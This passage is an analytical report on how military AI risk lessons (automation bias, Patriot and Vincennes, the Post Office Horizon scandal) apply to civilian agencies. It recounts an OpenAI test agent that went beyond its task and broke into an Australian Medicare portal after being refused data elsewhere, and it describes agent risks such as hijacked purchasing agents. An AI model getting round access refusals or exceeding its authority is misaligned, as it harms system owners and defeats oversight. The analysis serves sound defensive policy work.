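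The conclusion about chain reactions would need to be reconsidered if both claimants and the office used automated systems. Claimants' software might appeal against every refusal within seconds, and the office's software might respond to the surge with tighter checks and more refusals. This would create a feedback loop like the one on the stock market, and the office would need a way to pause it.

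## Human supervision and agents that exceed their instructions

A foreign ministry is fairly safe from chain reactions between automated systems as long as a person approves every step and would stop a bad one. An official who approves whatever the software proposes only delays the process, and the ministry may then rely on a protection it does not have.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a study for CSET, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when a customs officer has a lorry unpacked because of an alarm that the X-ray image plainly contradicts. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as when the officer waves through a suspicious lorry because there was no alarm.

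A high volume of proposals makes both errors more likely. Suppose an agent in a benefits office proposes 2,000 changes to claims a day, and 1% of them are wrong. Checking each change for ten minutes would take 333 hours, the daily work of about 42 people. Four reviewers would have about 58 seconds per change. They would also have little reason to stay alert, because someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time, despite letting every mistake through.

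Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's automatic protections had made pilots too dependent on them, although confusion from the many warnings also contributed to the crash. Customs officers who saw only the images that the software had flagged could similarly lose their skill, because they would forget what an ordinary load looks like.

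### Patriot crews and the USS Vincennes

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to order the launch. In its automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot units shot down coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

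They attribute this largely to how the Army had organised the work. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures and criticised the system's protocols, displays and software as unsuited to the mission.

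These incidents happened in actual use, but they were few, and analysts inferred the bias afterwards. A more sceptical crew might have made the same mistake, because it would have had to judge the aircraft mainly from the same radar data.

Teaching people to distrust the machine does not solve the problem either. The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but leaves more of the identification to sailors and warns them in training that the equipment can fail. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. The Patriot crews had made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong information, so an authority cannot judge its reviewers simply by how often they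 overrule the software.

### An experiment in nine countries

Only an experiment can show how readily people defer to a machine, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and the aircraft's features were partly or fully obscured.

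In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the adviser's influence. There were only two possible answers and half of the advice was wrong, so the adviser must have agreed with the participant's first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed with them, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

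Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's response to an AI adviser varied with their background in AI, measured by an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They conclude that people with no background in AI distrust it, while people with a little background overestimate it. The differences are modest, and few participants were experts. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

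Changing an answer can also be an improvement, since the adviser may be right. Among people who had done poorly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Half is roughly what one would expect from people who cannot tell good advice from bad. For a customs service, the share of changes that are improvements is a more useful measure than the rate of switching, because it shows whether review corrects errors.

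The experiment provides weaker evidence about time pressure. People with an AI adviser changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured aircraft and always came last. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Border officers have seen thousands of X-ray images, which may make them less likely to change their judgment on an AI's advice. In the experiment, participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

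### The Post Office's faulty accounts

Britain's state-owned Post Office is a civilian case in which nobody had to decide within seconds. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from branches where nothing had been stolen. The Post Office trusted the figures and accused the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. Some of the accused went to prison, and some died before the courts cleared them.

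Horizon was ordinary accounting software with faults and used no machine learning, so people can rely too heavily on a system even when it contains no AI. Officials had years to notice how unlikely it was that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters could hardly provide such evidence about a system they could not inspect.

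Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The first report of the public inquiry, published in 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Some of the apparent trust in the system was therefore the Post Office protecting itself. A benefits office could do the same if admitting one error meant reopening thousands of decisions.

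### Can a person approve every step?

MeriTalk (2026) reports that two American officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 disagreed about human supervision of AI. Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said that a human always has to be in the loop and that CBP was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies facing cutbacks and limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step as they used more AI. He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, with restricted access rights and continuous monitoring.

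Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than they seem to. The article does not specify whether Phogat meant that a person must approve every action or only the final decision. Rojas objected because of staffing and did not claim that agents work better unsupervised. But his objection also applies to CBP, because it already has more scans than its staff can read.

Agents make the staffing problem worse because they may take several steps to settle a single claim, whereas a cargo classifier produces one result per lorry. If each of the 2,000 changes in the invented benefits office took five steps and a person had to approve every step, the four reviewers would have less than 12 seconds for each. That is close to the time Horowitz and Kahn gave their volunteers. Rojas's alternative saves this time, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's report depends on the agent to mention its mistakes.

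The military finding that a person's approval may not amount to an independent check carries over to civilian systems "as it stands", because its causes are habits of attention and ways of organising work, which the Post Office case shows are also present in civilian institutions. How often such approvals fail and how much harm results carry over "with a different size". An engineer in a power company's control room may have as little time as a Patriot crew. A caseworker has more time for each decision but far more decisions to make, and a claimant can appeal, which a pilot under fire cannot. The percentages from the nine-country experiment should not be used in civilian risk estimates, because the participants were untrained volunteers with seven seconds to decide, and no agency makes decisions under those conditions.

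### The agent in the Medicare portal

An agent can also do harm by going beyond what its user authorised, even if no outsider has hijacked it. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, so an agent learns to look for another way when the first one fails. This is useful when a web page is broken but dangerous when the agent has been refused access, because an agent that does not reliably distinguish a fault from a prohibition may try to get around both.

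In June 2026, an OpenAI agent exceeded its instructions and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal with aggregate figures on the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI was testing the internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Before breaking into the portal, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

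The agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The portal's operator, Services Australia, learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it, and OpenAI took a long time to do so:

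| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
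| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the incident in a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It said checking the facts caused the delay between discovery and notification, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government's own reporting was imperfect too. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September stated that there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information, credentials "or data". Eight days earlier, OpenAI's email had described access to internal files. "Data" may have referred only to personal data, but a minister could easily have concluded that the agent had seen nothing.

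### The hearing and its aftermath

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. This was probably the day's most important admission for a state that relies on its own monitoring.

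In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had named three other websites that the agent might have visited, and Marles had called those contacts entirely normal. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

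KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a more recent hack within 48 hours, faster than in the earlier case. Kwon credited the speed to real-time monitoring of models during tests. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Both companies were describing searches of their own records.

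On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese announced mandatory reporting by AI companies and a regulator that can impose penalties, with legislation planned for 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review had recommended only that officials consider reporting requirements, with no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Until parliament acts, a public body still depends largely on the developer choosing to tell it that an agent has broken in.

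Marles said in September that the breach raised the question of whether a crime had been committed, which remains unsettled. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. Officials are now considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent such conduct, which might avoid the difficulty of proving intent.

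The breach happened in actual use, so it is strong evidence that an agent can enter a government system without permission. The details are less certain because many of them come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the breach is described. But Services Australia did check its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

### Unintended engagements and uninvited agents

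In military usage, an unintended engagement is an attack on something the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The two Patriot shootdowns are typical examples. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American campaign group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of a weapon are largely fixed once it is in service. ARI therefore wants a weapon certified before the military signs a contract for it, so that buyers know where the weapon is likely to fail.

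The Medicare breach resembles an unintended engagement in that a machine harmed someone its user had not meant to harm, but the causes differed. The Patriots were meant to shoot down aircraft and misidentified their targets. OpenAI's agent had a harmless task and used means that nobody had authorised. More accurate identification would have saved the aircraft but would not have kept the agent out of the portal, since there is no sign that the agent mistook the portal for something else.

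The military finding about unintended engagements therefore carries over to agents that exceed their authority "by analogy only". It suggests that, before buying an agent, a public body should find out what the agent does when a system refuses it access. It does not show how often the agent would try to get around the refusal.

The Medicare breach is better evidence than the Patriot cases for a benefits office that plans to use its own agent. The office's risk may be smaller, because it would normally buy a model with the safeguards that OpenAI's test agent lacked. But the office's agent would start inside the network, with permission to open claimants' files. It could exceed its authority without breaking into anything, by opening a file it had no reason to read, and the access log would look normal.

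The Patriot lessons about training and operating modes do not carry over to an agent that belongs to someone else. They depend on an operator who answers to the organisation at risk. The Army had such operators and could retrain them after the shootdowns. Services Australia had none, because it had not bought the agent, could not have tested it and did not know that it existed. This conclusion should be reviewed if Australia's planned regulator gains a say in how developers test their agents, because the state would then have some control over agents it does not own.

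The breach also exposes a gap in threat models that cover only deliberate attackers. The Medicare portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, so a hostile state or a criminal would have had little reason to attack it. The agent went there because its task was to find figures on medical spending. An authority that protects its websites according to their value to an enemy would probably have secured this one last.

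## Where military analysis misleads or falls silent

Some civilian risks hardly appear in the military literature, because armies do not serve a public that can apply, complain and sue. A civilian authority that takes its list of risks from that literature will overlook them. It may also adopt assumptions that suit a war, such as that some losses are acceptable, and so harm the people it is supposed to serve.

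### Benefit fraud and unequal treatment

Soldiers generally want their army's AI system to work. Most benefit claimants also want the benefits office to work, but some gain by misleading it, which may take no technical skill. In 2013, Dutch television exposed gangs that brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed allowances in their names. The tax authority paid in advance and checked claims later, so the gangs could collect the money first.

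AI can create similar loopholes that appear in no written rule. If software learns that claims from certain addresses are rarely fraudulent and pays them unchecked, a gang can file claims until it discovers the pattern. Fraud becomes a security matter when organised groups commit it on a large scale during a crisis. In 2023 GAO estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic was lost to fraud.

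Fraud detection can also do great damage. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare-benefit claims staff should review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that it did not show reviewers why it had flagged a file. Many parents who had made small mistakes, or none, had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the harm, since the authority also interpreted the law as requiring full repayment for minor errors.

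Unequal treatment is primarily an injustice, but it also gives fraudsters an advantage. Suppose an office can check 10% of its claims, and its software directs 90% of those checks at a group that makes up 20% of claimants. The office then checks 45% of that group's claims and only 1.25% of everyone else's. If a gang recruits its claimants outside the group, each of their claims is one-eighth as likely to be checked as it would be under random selection.

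A hostile state or an extremist movement can also exploit the resentment. In the winter of 2021–22, a social media campaign falsely claimed that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. No AI system was at fault, but the campaign shows how distrust of a welfare office can lead to threats against its staff and the country. Such a campaign would be much harder to rebut if the authority really had treated a minority unfairly.

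### Reasons, appeals and small authorities

Unlike an army that identifies an enemy's vehicle as a target, a public authority normally has to explain its decision to the person affected when it refuses a benefit, and that person can appeal. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined personal data from several agencies to look for fraud. It tried to keep the system's risk model secret, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how the model worked. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

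The government's worry was reasonable, because a fraudster who learns that an address triggered a refusal can use a different address. But an honest claimant who doesn't learn the reason for a refusal can't correct a wrong entry in his file. Random checks avoid part of this conflict, because an office can announce them without making them easier to evade.

Appeals also help to detect attacks and faults. Suppose claimants normally win 5% of their appeals, and the rate rises to 15% after a software update. The cause may be a bad update, poisoned data or a change in the law, but the office knows to investigate. If it makes appeals difficult, it loses this warning. An army seldom gets such a warning, because the people in a wrongly identified vehicle may have been killed and so cannot report the error.

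The military literature also serves small authorities poorly, because it mostly assumes an organisation with specialists. In November 2023, hackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station run by the water authority of Aliquippa, a small city in Pennsylvania. The hackers chose the controller because an Israeli company had made it. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. According to the US agencies, the hackers probably got into such devices because the devices were connected to the internet with a default password or no password.

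The attack did not involve AI, but it shows that a foreign state can target a small authority simply because of a product it bought. If such an authority bought an AI model to control its pumps, advice to red-team the model would help it little. The authority would need a supplier that delivers the system with safe settings, and a neighbouring or national body that answers calls at night.

### Assumptions that fit a war

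Military analysts often assume that an enemy is present. In a war zone, half the vehicles on a road may be the enemy's. If a classifier flags 90% of enemy vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, then among 1,000 vehicles it flags 450 enemy and 25 civilian ones, and about 95% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose a benefits office uses equally accurate software, and 0.5% of its claims are fraudulent. Among 100,000 claims, the software flags 450 of the 500 fraudulent ones and 4,975 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Officials who treat every flagged claimant as an opponent will therefore be wrong about most of them.

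Michigan had a similar problem, though it was caused by poor rules rather than by the rarity of fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment software treated discrepancies in people's records as fraud and issued accusations without human review. The agency later checked 22,427 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong.

Military analysis also assumes that some losses are acceptable. A commander may sacrifice some vehicles to win a battle, and the law of war tolerates unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A benefits office has no comparable permission to refuse an honest family because its fraud checks save money. An ambulance service must decide whom to help first, but it follows medical rules that its staff can explain and defend.

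In a memo of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) made its assumption about urgency explicit. It ordered its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. It also told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

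The order covers administrative work as well as weapons. One of its seven lead projects gives AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, and another develops agents for office work. These projects are the part of military AI most like a civilian ministry's, so a ministry might copy the department's methods without noticing that they were designed for a race with a rival. A benefits office has no such rival, and if it replaced its model within 30 days of every release, it would have to repeat its tests each time or make decisions with an untested model.

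*The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an opinion article in Inkstick, argues that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how reliable the systems are. This is somewhat exaggerated, because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the memo's public text sets no limit on how often the systems may fail.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on risk thresholds

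Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) had already warned in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the rush to adopt military AI would lower the accepted standard of safety for civilians as well as soldiers. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and they co-wrote *Mind the Gap* with a third author.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered the quantitative study of risk. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the normal risks of daily life. Khlaaf and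 Myers West point out that the United States set such limits through regulators and elected representatives even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

No such limits exist for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have set their own, which they justify by the need to stay ahead of China, and have changed the meaning of established engineering terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Developers now use the term for claims about general models, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

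They argue that the armed forces are adopting these weaker methods and that civilian systems may follow, because military safety standards "can set precedents" for civilian ones. They name policing, energy and border control as areas at risk. They recommend keeping the established military standards and letting civil society, legislatures and courts decide how much risk from AI is tolerable.

This argument is untested, and later events support only part of it. The 2026 memo confirms that the Pentagon was willing to trade safety for speed. But a member of the president's cabinet made that decision, so the memo does not show technologists taking it away from the government.

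The claim about precedents is plausible. Failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, began as a US military procedure in 1949 and is now routine in car manufacturing. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that the military also borrows from civilian practice. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) applies a car safety standard to military systems because the military standard gives little guidance on how to reduce risks of different levels. Neither example shows that a lower military threshold for AI has already lowered a civilian one.

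### How two standards rate the same danger

The military standard in question is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which Khlaaf and Myers West cite as an example of a standard that defines acceptable risk. An engineer first assigns each possible accident to one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" means that it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers lesser but still serious harm, including losses from $1 million to $10 million, and "marginal" begins at a lost working day or $100,000. The engineer then estimates how probable the accident is and reads the risk level from a table:

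| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If a control model is likely to add a lethal dose of chlorine to drinking water at some time in the system's life, the accident's probability is "occasional" and the risk is high. A mechanical limit on the dose might lower the probability to "remote" and the risk to serious. The risk cannot fall below medium as long as a death remains possible.

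The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures, although representatives of the users must agree if the risk is serious or high. The table alone therefore does not determine whether the system is run. According to 2005 slides from the NDIA, the American defence industry's association, a committee took the figure of one in a million, below which an accident counts as "improbable", from the munitions field, where it seemed unattainable. Khlaaf and Myers West thus give the military standard too much credit if they see it as the product of democratic deliberation.

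IEC 61508, a civilian standard for electronic safety systems in industry, starts from a different definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2022), explains that tolerable risk is what people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Engineers work backwards from that level to how reliable a protective system must be. Suppose a pipeline without protection would have a fatal burst once in 10 years, and society tolerates one in 20,000 years. The protection must reduce the risk by a factor of

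20,000 ÷ 10 = 2,000

so it may fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it has to act, or 0.05%. That puts it in the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which allows a failure rate between 0.01% and 0.1%.

The civilian method suits a water company better because it starts with a limit that the company's engineers did not choose. Someone still has to find out what society tolerates, and in practice a regulator or the company itself may have to guess. The military table is quicker to use when nobody has good data, but its coarseness is a problem for critical state functions because it puts an accident that kills one person in the same category as one that kills a thousand.

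Numbers from different standards can also mislead when their units differ. Civil aviation aims for less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that an aircraft may have about 100 faults that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. This looks a thousand times stricter than the military figure of one in a million, but the military figure applies to the whole life of an item. An airliner that flies 60,000 hours in its life (an assumed figure) would have a chance of

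60,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.00006

or 60 in a million, of suffering each such accident. On the military scale that is "remote", one step worse than "improbable". Aviation is stricter in another way. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), since revised, no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely, however rare that failure may be.

The military standard MIL-STD-882E and the civilian standard IEC 61508 both miss much of what went wrong in the Dutch benefits scandal. MIL-STD-882E covers deaths, injuries, environmental damage and material losses, but not the loss of a right, so strictly it would not treat the wrongful repayment demands as an accident. If an official scored them anyway, the standard's definition of monetary loss would clearly include the €2.75 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on the tax authority in 2021,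 but not the families' debts. IEC 61508 also concerns physical harm, so switching to it would not solve this problem.

Both standards rely on the probability of failure, which is a poor guide when an attacker chooses the conditions. An authority using either standard therefore also needs a threat model.

### What defence experience is worth

Defence organisations can reasonably claim to know more than civilian authorities about working under attack. They have long planned for opponents who adapt, and they practise working through equipment failures. The US Army could study the Patriot shootdowns and change how it trained its crews, but the Aliquippa water authority had no comparable organisation behind it when it was hacked.

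MIL-STD-882E contains some of this experience. It ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with removing the hazard first and warning signs, procedures and training last, and discourages relying on that last group alone for the two worst categories of accident. The same advice applies to a power company that plans to manage a dangerous AI controller by telling its engineers to watch it. The standard also requires a record of every known hazard, the measures against it and who accepted the remaining risk. Few benefits offices are likely to have such a record for their software.

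Experience with older equipment does not automatically extend to AI. The Pentagon's testing process, for example, lacked a stage for AI security. According to slides from the NDIA, a 2024 review found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The Department of the Air Force's safety rules of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refer to the standard, so it remained in use. But the board that can waive non-statutory requirements could probably set it aside for a particular AI project, because it rests on department policy.

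Khlaaf and Myers West are right that an authority should set its limits before it buys a system and test the system for its actual task. They are less convincing when they present military standards as a safeguard for the public, because those standards leave the decision to officials and ignore the harms that matter most in a benefits office. Defenders of military experience are right that it helps in power, water and border control, where there are capable opponents and methods for testing equipment under attack are useful, but their case is weak where the supposed opponent is a citizen with a legal claim.

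Political scientists call the wider problem "securitisation". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described it as presenting an issue as a threat to survival and persuading an audience that it justifies emergency measures. Wæver thought it was usually better to move issues back into ordinary politics. But Stefan Elbe (2006) found that treating HIV/AIDS as a security threat could raise money and political attention. He also warned that it could give soldiers and intelligence services more influence and put their needs ahead of other patients'.

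A small water authority would probably gain from the label, because it lacks money and specialists and makes few decisions about individuals that it could keep secret. The label is riskier for a benefits office. The office can treat an intrusion into its computers as a security matter and keep the details of its defences confidential, but that does not justify refusing to tell a claimant why it rejected his claim.

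## Choosing safeguards, with a worked assessment

Once an authority knows which risks carry over, it has to decide which safeguards to pay for. Armed forces rely on five that civilian bodies could copy: red teaming, tests under realistic conditions, separate networks, narrow access rights and manual procedures for when the system fails. Official guidance recommends all five but doesn't include prices or failure rates, so an authority has to estimate both for its own system.

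### Five defence practices and how they fail

Most of the cost of red teaming is skilled labour. DARPA's contracts for attacking military vehicles run to $4 million or more, but testing a single civilian assistant would cost far less. Three specialists working for 20 days at $1,500 a day each (an invented rate) would cost $90,000. The results become outdated when the supplier changes the model, so tests need repeating, and four full tests a year would cost $360,000. The authority can save the successful attacks and rerun them automatically after each update, though this only detects known weaknesses.

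Red teaming also fails when nobody can act on the findings. A software company can usually patch an ordinary flaw, but Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out that some AI failures have no clear patch. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, their CSET report on a workshop with American operators and officials, adds that red teaming does not always translate directly from cybersecurity to AI. Red teaming is therefore most useful to an authority that can withdraw an access right or add a check without waiting for the supplier.

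An army tests realistically by sending real crews out in bad weather. A civilian authority can run a new system alongside the old one for some months without acting on its output, though this doubles the work. When such a trial fails, it is usually because nothing dangerous happens during it. An emergency centre that orders ten evacuations a year would see only two or three in three months. Replaying the records of past emergencies adds more cases, but those records contain no attacks on AI. Physical plants are even harder to test. Participants in the CSET workshop said that thorough tests of AI that controls equipment can be prohibitively expensive or even technically impossible.

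Armed forces keep their classified networks separate from the internet, which means duplicate equipment, slow updates and awkward file transfers. Separation usually fails because somebody makes a connection for convenience. In 2008 an infected flash drive in a US military laptop in the Middle East let malware spread to classified networks. Separation suits a waterworks, whose pumps can run without the internet. A benefits office has to read documents from outside, but it can separate the software that reads them from the software that makes payments.

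Narrow access rights, which security specialists call "least privilege", take staff time, because someone has to list the rights each task needs and deal with complaints when the software blocks legitimate work. They usually fail gradually, as people add rights for new tasks and forget to remove the old ones. Narrow rights also cannot prevent misuse of a right the task requires. An agent that corrects benefit claims must be able to change them, and if it is hijacked, it can use the same right to falsify them.

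A manual fallback requires people who can still do the work. In Aliquippa, staff could still run the hacked pumping station by hand. If 40 operators each practise for one day a quarter (invented figures), the authority loses 160 working days a year, or about three-quarters of a full-time post. Managers are tempted to cancel this practice because it seems useless while the system works. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed it in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation.

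An authority with little money should start with narrow access rights and a manual fallback. These limit the damage even from attacks nobody has foreseen, whereas red-teaming covers only the attacks the team thinks to try.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. Their cybersecurity agencies released joint advice on AI agents on 30 April 2026, the date given by the NSA (2026), one of the American agencies involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the full text. It sorts the risks into five groups:

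- Privilege risks: an agent has more rights than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials and acts in its name.
- Design and configuration risks: for example, the software checks an agent's permission once at start-up and keeps relying on that answer after circumstances have changed.
- Behaviour risks: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
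- Structural risks: errors spread through connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next treats it as true.
- Accountability risks: so many agents and tools contribute to a result that nobody can establish what caused it.

One of the document's scenarios shows how these groups combine. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only on the first day. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step.

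The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting with clearly defined tasks, gradually giving the agent more freedom, and prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether the organisation could eliminate a repetitive task instead of automating it.

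Taken literally, this advice rules out agents for the central tasks of most critical state functions, since a task such as stopping a family's benefits is sensitive and not low-risk. Yet the same document says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Its scenarios are invented and it reports no test results, so by the standards applied to military findings it counts as argument rather than evidence. The advice is still sensible where evidence is scarce, because an authority can correct a reversible mistake whatever caused it.

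Sorting actions by reversibility also makes human review more realistic. The agencies recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. In the invented benefits office with 2,000 changes a day, four reviewers had less than a minute for each. If only 100 of those changes stop or reduce a payment and the rest are easy to undo, the same reviewers could spend about 19 minutes on each of the 100. The office would then check only a sample of the others.

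The weakest recommendation is that redundant agents should check each other's work. The agencies give no figures for how well this works, and two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. The agencies concede that current evaluations of agents only partly reflect real conditions, so an office would have to measure for itself how much a second agent helps.

### AI in control rooms and the operators who cannot afford it

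The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a plant needs it at all, set up rules and tests for it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

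The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They say these models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. Models that predict equipment failures are more common in the operational parts of a plant, while language models are more common in its business offices.

In outline, the recommended arrangement for a waterworks would have the control network send a copy of its sensor readings through a one-way connection to an AI system, which analyses the copy without standing access to the pumps. When the system predicts a fault, an engineer compares the prediction with another source, such as a vibration sensor or the sound of the pump. If the system's accuracy falls below a fixed threshold, the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The company tests all this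 first on separate equipment, then on realistic hardware that is not in use, and finally in the plant.

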